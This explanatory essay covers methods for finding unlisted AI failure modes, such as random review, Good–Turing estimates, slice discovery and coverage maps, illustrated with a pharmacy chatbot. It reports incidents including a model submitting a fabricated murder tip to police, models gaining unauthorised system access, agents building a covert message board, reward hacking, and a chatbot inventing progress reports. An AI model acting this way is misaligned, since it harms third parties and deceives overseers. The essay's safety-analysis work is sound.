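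On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The model was in an automated test that involved "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One of those pages had a form for the public to submit information about the case. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

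Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's report. Anthropic acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but the model would have had to classify it that way itself.

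A hazard analysis of the action "submit a form" might have revealed this gap. Some forms have no important effect, while others can be used to summon an ambulance or accuse somebody of a crime. Because the test pages were chosen at random, nobody knew beforehand which kind the model would encounter. A simple ban on all submissions would have excluded the dangerous ones, but the test would then have measured less.

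The false tip did little damage because the police website's filter marked it as spam and it never reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Anthropic deserves no credit for that filter. The company described the impact of the incidents in its report as minimal, but the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

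It would be unfair to judge the original test by the warnings that came later. On 18 July, OpenAI had not yet disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not report a related problem until 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

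Those warnings are more relevant to the delay. Anthropic's July review covered transcripts of cybersecurity tests, but the false tip came from an ordinary web-browsing test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a new monitor that looks for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. Haiku was meant to be on the internet, so its tip would not have fitted either description. Haiku is also a small model, first released in October 2025, and developers naturally watch their most powerful models more closely.

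Anthropic later searched more widely. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a review that looked for models that had reached the open internet. A search for break-ins could still miss a politely worded message in a public form.

Anthropic disclosed the false tip on 9 October along with other unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most of those cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so a longer list of forbidden actions would not have been enough. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

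### What the accident record leaves out

After an accident, an earlier warning looks much clearer than it did at the time. Suppose a company's responders receive 500 alerts a year like the one on 27 June, and one of them precedes a disaster. Stopping work after every alert would prevent the disaster but also cause 499 unnecessary stops. Without knowing how many similar alerts came to nothing, an outsider can't say whether the staff who let the test continue were careless or followed a rule that had usually worked. The rule may still have been a poor one. Pausing a test for a few hours does little harm compared with an attack on another company, so even 499 unnecessary stops might be justified.

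The record also omits the failures that developers prevented. Suppose a system has 100 faults that could each cause a serious incident, 90 of them in listed regions and 10 elsewhere. If oversight stops 95% of the faults in the listed regions and none of the others, there will be about 4.5 incidents in the listed regions and 10 elsewhere. Someone studying those incidents would find that 69% fell outside the watched regions and might conclude that the developer had chosen badly, even though the list covered 90% of the dangerous faults.

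There is also a bias in the other direction, because people are less likely to notice a failure where nobody is looking. If only half of the ten incidents outside the list had come to light, the share outside the list would fall from 69% to 53%, and the list would look better only because failures had gone unnoticed. The false tip almost went unnoticed. It was among the spam on a police website, and the police learned where it came from only after Anthropic found it.

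## How can a developer tell that the list is incomplete?

A failure outside the watched regions may not appear in any of a developer's reports, so the pharmacy chain needs some checks that don't start from its list. The simplest is to keep reading randomly chosen conversations.

Suppose the chain sets aside 500 of its 2,000 monthly reviews for conversations drawn from all traffic, which makes 6,000 a year. If a new kind of failure occurs 500 times a month, reviewers have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once within a year. The chance falls to 45% if the failure occurs 100 times a month, and to 6% if it occurs ten times a month, which is the rate of dangerous answers about children's doses.

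Random review is still useful for finding unexpected inputs that are common, and it can reveal a change in who uses the assistant before anything goes wrong. If 1% of conversations came from care homes, reviewers would see about five of those conversations a month and could ask why one customer was ordering for 40 people.

Finding every kind of failure above a given frequency takes a larger sample than finding one particular kind. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as the coupon collector's problem of working out how many random draws it takes to complete a set. The method adds an imaginary undiscovered category to the known ones and calculates how many recordings would probably include them all. To find 20 equally rare kinds of failure, the chain would need about twice as many reviews as to find one.

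A larger sample doesn't help find failures that don't show in the transcript, such as the wrong dose for the parent on the adult account. To find such cases, the chain could phone 50 randomly chosen customers a month who had asked about a dose and ask who took the medicine.

### Random samples read by software

AI models can read far more conversations than staff can. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses AI models to look for new failures before a release. The researchers take a uniform random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.

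A retrospective analysis of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases showed that the search would have revealed "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking new to GPT-5.1, before that model's release. The lowest rate the search could be expected to detect was about 0.003%. At the pharmacy, that would be 30 conversations a month, so the ten dangerous answers about children's doses would fall below the limit.

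The method can discover a failure and still misjudge how common it is. For the later GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mostly attribute the gap to differences between the simulated and real settings. Their sample also left out business customers and every conversation with an attached file. For the pharmacy, this would be like leaving out every conversation with an uploaded prescription. Randomly sampling more of the remaining conversations would not correct the omission.

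A pharmacy chain launching its first assistant has no old conversations to replay, but it could use questions that customers have sent to its pharmacists. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative predictions from a public collection of chats, which suggests that questions from another source can still help.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

A random sample of failures also contains information about the failures missing from it. Suppose the chain has collected 400 failures at random and sorted them into 30 kinds, 12 of which have turned up only once. The *Good–Turing* estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of one-off kinds divided by the number of failures:

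12/400 = 3%

*Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after working with Alan Turing on codebreaking at Bletchley Park. We can see why it works by treating each of the 400 failures in turn as if it had arrived last. That failure would have added a new kind to the list only if no other failure was of the same kind, which is true of 12 of them.

The algebra gives the same answer. Suppose one kind of failure makes up a share p of all failures. The chance that it appears exactly once among n failures is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it is absent from those n and appears next is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Dividing the first by n gives p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is almost equal to the second when p is small. Summed over all kinds, this means the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is approximately the expected number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n.

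*STADS* (2018) applies this reasoning to software testing by treating each new program behaviour as a new species. It also uses the inverse of the estimate as a forecast, so at 3% the chain should expect about 33 more failures before a new kind appears.

In the invented figures used earlier, the assistant fails in about 0.7% of conversations, so the chain would have to review some 58,000 random conversations to collect 400 failures. At 500 a month, that would take nearly ten years. An AI reviewer could screen that many in a day. If it caught every failure and wrongly flagged 1% of sound conversations, staff would have fewer than 1,000 to check. But the count would leave out any kind of failure that the AI reviewer can't recognise.

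The estimate is unreliable when the sample is small. If the chain had ten failures, two of each of five kinds, the formula would put the chance of the next failure being of a new kind at zero, even though other kinds could still exist. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that a stopping rule based on this estimate alone may stop too early for that reason. Even with 400 failures, the count of 12 could easily have been 8 or 16, which would give an estimate of 2% or 4%.

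One conversation can also contain several new failures. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives a made-up example in which the hundredth test of a program reaches a long stretch of unexplored code. The number of one-off items jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimated probability of a discovery rises to an impossible 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain a one-off item. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%. On eight real programs, this method reduced the typical error to a fifth. The chain should likewise count conversations instead of separate mistakes.

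### When the estimate fails

The Good–Turing estimate is valid only if future failures are drawn from the same source and in the same way as past ones. Aimed reviews break that assumption. If staff added 400 failures of known kinds from children's doses and sedatives, the estimate would fall to 1.5% or less, even though they had learned nothing about the rest of the traffic. The estimate must therefore use only the random reviews.

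The same problem arises when a test program concentrates on whatever worked before, as CART does. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied software that generates test inputs this way. The usual estimators put the remaining risk far too low, because the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search improves. An engineer who relied on these estimates might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety.

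An attacker breaks the assumption more thoroughly. A thief looks for whatever the chain hasn't blocked, so the next fraud is likely to be of a new kind, even if few of the last 400 honest failures were. A replacement model can also fail in ways the old one never did, so the count has to start again. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* lists the product, the testing tool and the definition of a distinct bug among the things that must stay the same. The definition matters just as much here, because if the chain split "wrong dose" into a separate kind for each medicine, many more kinds would appear only once and the estimate would go up.

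The estimate doesn't measure severity, so the unseen 3% could be odd formatting or fatal advice. Using the same invented figures, that 3% would be about 200 failures a month, which might all be of one kind or of 200 different kinds.

### Overlapping lists

A developer can also estimate the total from the overlap between incomplete lists, which is how the researchers in the warfarin clinics arrived at 190 risks. Suppose the chain learns of 60 kinds of failure from customers' complaints and 40 from pharmacists' corrections, and 12 are on both lists. The complaints then include 12 of the 40 kinds that pharmacists found, or 30%. If they also include 30% of all kinds, then 60 is 30% of the total, so there are 200 kinds, of which the chain knows 88.

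Like the clinics' figure, this one assumes that the lists are independent. Obvious mistakes will probably appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions none of them had recorded, and showed that the method can fail badly without warning. On a test system whose logging components actually broke down, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs analysed, excluding 23 others. In a simulation, two of the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the third record couldn't capture. The range then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, though it was almost as narrow as before.

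### Searching for weak regions automatically

These estimates indicate roughly how much is missing but not where. Researchers have written software to search for weak regions since at least 2018, when Slice Finder looked for them among categories already recorded in the data. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that early tools of this kind only work if somebody has already recorded the right category. Domino, the 2022 software behind the earlier example of racing cars, avoids this by grouping images according to both their content and the model's errors. A person then describes what the images in each group have in common.

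Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people describe those groups correctly. They recruited 15 computer science students who knew some machine learning and showed each of them 12 groups of photographs containing objects, such as giraffes, trains or broccoli, that an image model had often failed to detect. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's mistakes. For each group, the student wrote down where the model seemed weak, for example "broccoli on pizza".

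The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its overall accuracy for that object.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino had a statistically significant advantage over a random selection of mistakes. A description that fitted most of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be right than one that fitted fewer. Three students saw each group, and all three agreed about only a quarter of the groups that the tools produced. Johnson and colleagues think the tools mislead people by picking out the failures within a category. For example, twenty missed stop signs in snow look like a problem with snow, even if the model detects most other snowy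 stop signs.

The study shows how often people's conclusions were right, but not how many weak regions the tools missed. It also left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because the researchers couldn't find 15 matching photographs for each. Some of those descriptions may have covered rare situations, which are the ones a safety team most needs to find.

Newer tools work on language models. *BehaviorBox* looks for specific kinds of text on which one model does better than another, which could help the chain when it replaces its assistant's model. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether examples belong to a suspected weak region, and the software uses the answers to refine the region's boundary. The researchers tested this on toxic-comment classifiers. *ProbeLLM* (2026) writes new tests instead of sorting old ones. It explores the kinds of test that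 seem likely to expose failures, groups the failures into recurring patterns, and found a much wider range of weaknesses than fixed benchmarks did.

All these tools need some sign that an answer is bad. If nobody has marked the parent's conversation as a mistake, no grouping of mistakes will include it.

### Reading users' reactions

The person on the other side of the conversation sometimes provides that sign. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. The models weren't given a list of failures to look for. They grouped what they found into themes. These are some of the published examples:

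| What ChatGPT did | How the user reacted |
|---|---|
| Gave details of the wrong earthquake, then denied that there had been a recent one nearby | Questioned the answer several times |
| Promised to work in the background and invented progress reports | Waited for hours and grew frustrated |
| Wrote a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows without a backup | Reported losing all their data |
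| Polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams | Showed distress in the messages themselves |

Sheahan acknowledges that finding the last one was luck, because the software had reacted to the distress in the user's draft messages and not to the possible scam.

Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This is a useful clue but a modest one, because if 1% of ordinary conversations contained a violation, about 98% of the flagged ones would still contain none. The groupings also matched known differences between GPT-4o and its successors, which shows that the method picks up real patterns, but not that it finds most of the unknown ones.

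It misses satisfied customers, such as the parent who leaves happy with a dangerous answer. The chain should also group conversations by subject, whether or not the customer was satisfied, and have a pharmacist read a few from any group that is new or growing.

### Open-ended audits

An audit can create situations that haven't happened in real use. In Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, one AI model simulates users and surroundings over many turns, and another judges the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

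The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first trial, on 14 leading models, found deception and *whistleblowing*, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. A team listing the ways an assistant could cause harm might well leave out whistleblowing, because it looks like good behaviour until the model gets the facts wrong. Claude Haiku's false murder tip was a cruder example of the same danger.

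These audits also depend partly on a list, because the auditor starts from written scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new ones. In more recent work, Anthropic's researchers first hypothesised situations in which an agent's failure would be harmful, and software then explored each one far more widely than a person could. The chain could give the auditor deliberately vague instructions, such as "be a customer whose situation the assistant has misunderstood". An auditor model might generate the parent's case without help, but it is unlikely to include the fact that the local hospital's letters take two weeks.

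### Coverage-driven verification

None of the checks so far records what remains untested. Chip designers keep such a record with *coverage-driven verification*. Like the aviation researchers, they count the tests in each combination of conditions, but they also generate random tests across those conditions. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* calls coverage-driven verification the standard method for checking chips and says it is heavily used in vehicle safety.

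Foretellix sells testing software for automated vehicles, and its Yoav Hollander, who helped to invent the method, wants AI developers to adopt it. Foretellix's *Coverage-driven alignment* gives this made-up extract from a map of tests:

| Temptation | Model's role | Tests done, compared with the plan | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Running a company | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
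| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

Testers have done less than a quarter of the testing they planned for the first row, which would seem the least worrying if judged by failure rates alone.

Testing every combination is usually impossible, so Hollander starts with single values or pairs and varies everything else at random. Suppose the pharmacy's map has five dimensions with four values each: who is asking, who will take the medicine, the type of medicine, the state of the record, and the action the assistant is about to take. That makes 1,024 full combinations but only 160 pairs, and each test covers ten pairs. The software will eventually combine "adult account holder" with "young child" and "common painkiller", even if nobody has thought of that parent. It can generate this case only because somebody made "who will take the medicine" a dimension.

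The proposal also uses the map for training, building on Anthropic's finding that Claude behaved better after learning from documents and stories that explain the reasons for good conduct. A developer would write a few such stories for each combination, train on them, and test every combination. The developer would repeat the tests after later training that rewards the model for completing long tasks. If that training had damaged the model's behaviour, the developer would repair it or go back to an earlier version, and would not release the model if neither worked.

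When a test fails, Hollander first varies its details to find out how far the problem extends. If the map already includes that area, the model needs more training there. The failure may instead reveal what he calls a "spec bug", a situation the developer's rules don't cover, in which case the map needs a new dimension. Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026) applies this to the message board that OpenAI's agents used before the attack on Hugging Face. Closing the board was not enough, because the agents built another within days. Hollander would add "ways for agents to communicate" to the map and test all of them.

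He also blames the delay in discovering the board on a missing check. A map can show that a situation has been tested thoroughly even though nobody checked for what went wrong in it. The general point is good, but OpenAI later reported that some of its staff had seen the board and not acted, so a new check might not have been enough.

### Objections to the map

Hollander describes the proposal as "a methodology import argument, not a result", and no published trial shows that it makes a language model safer. He thinks the hardest problem is that the number of dimensions keeps growing. A car deals with roads, weather and other traffic, but an AI running a company could enter any business and follow any strategy. He suggests mapping one kind of business at a time, or organising the map by how harm occurs. The pharmacy's job is narrower, so its map is more manageable.

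One reader objected that the method is largely unnecessary if a developer relies on giving the model a good character, since more experienced chief executives aren't more ethical. Hollander answered that testing is meant to show where the character holds and where it doesn't, not to improve it, and that a developer who writes few explicit rules has more unmapped regions to check. The reply is convincing on that point, but it doesn't show that a map would help find the exceptions sooner than an open-ended audit.

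Hollander concedes that the method is weaker against deliberate opponents, whether hackers or a model that already hides its aims, because a failure rate is not very informative when an opponent can trigger the worst case at will. The testing is also expensive. Vehicle makers pay for it under pressure from accident investigations and lawsuits, but he sees no equivalent pressure yet on AI developers.

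*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises a further objection from vehicle testing itself. It warns that a growing catalogue of scenarios may never be enough if dangerous situations have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of very rare events. Suppose each of 10,000 situations made the pharmacy's assistant fail once in ten million conversations. Together they would cause 1,000 failures a month, and finding and fixing 100 of the situations would prevent only ten of those failures. The chain would then do better to limit the damage from any failure, for example by having a pharmacist approve orders for high-risk medicines.

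Vehicle developers don't treat their catalogues as complete. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a library of scenarios that Waymo keeps adding to. Because the scenarios aren't weighted by how often they happen on the road, Waymo doesn't use the results to estimate a crash rate, and it also relies on other methods.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes one rule for when to stop testing, which is when additional tests hardly increase coverage. But coverage also levels off when the test generator no longer produces new kinds of tests, so the developer should try a different generator, or a different group of people, before concluding that little is left to find.

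### When to redraw the list

Some events should make the chain revise its list without waiting for an estimate or an audit.

| Event | Example | What the chain should do |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A pharmacist stops an order at an outdated dose | Look for other orders with the same cause, including ones that went out |
| New tool or permission | Customers can upload prescriptions | Repeat the hazard analysis and threat model before switching it on |
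| New users | Care homes start ordering | Sample their conversations separately and ask their staff what could go wrong |
| New ability | The chain moves to a more capable model | Repeat the tests in every severe region, and test dangers that the old model was too weak to pose |

A near miss can reveal a problem that a single repair won't fix. If the chain only corrects one customer's record, the next letter from the hospital will cause the same problem. Mowshowitz makes this criticism of AI developers in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, arguing that using failures to find the underlying problem can work, but patching one symptom after another leaves "a time bomb". To collect more near misses, Foretellix suggests rewarding models for reporting tasks that are impossible or badly designed. It adds that this method misses problems that no model reports.

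OpenAI's experience shows why a new ability belongs in the table. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. The pause was the right response, but it came only after the model had been in use inside the company. If longer tasks had been a trigger for revision, OpenAI might have written some of those tests before giving staff access.

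A change in users is the easiest to overlook, because no engineer has to approve it. Foretellix recommends tracking how often real use falls into each part of the map, and halting the system in extreme cases where the developer's expectations were badly wrong. The chain could set in advance a threshold for reviewing the list, such as any group of conversations doubling its share of traffic within three months.

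A change can also be too slow to trigger any of these rules, so the chain should redraw the list at least once a year and include someone who hasn't worked on it before. Unless the budget grows, each new region will leave fewer reviews for the others. The 500 random reviews will be the most tempting to cut, since in most months they find nothing serious.
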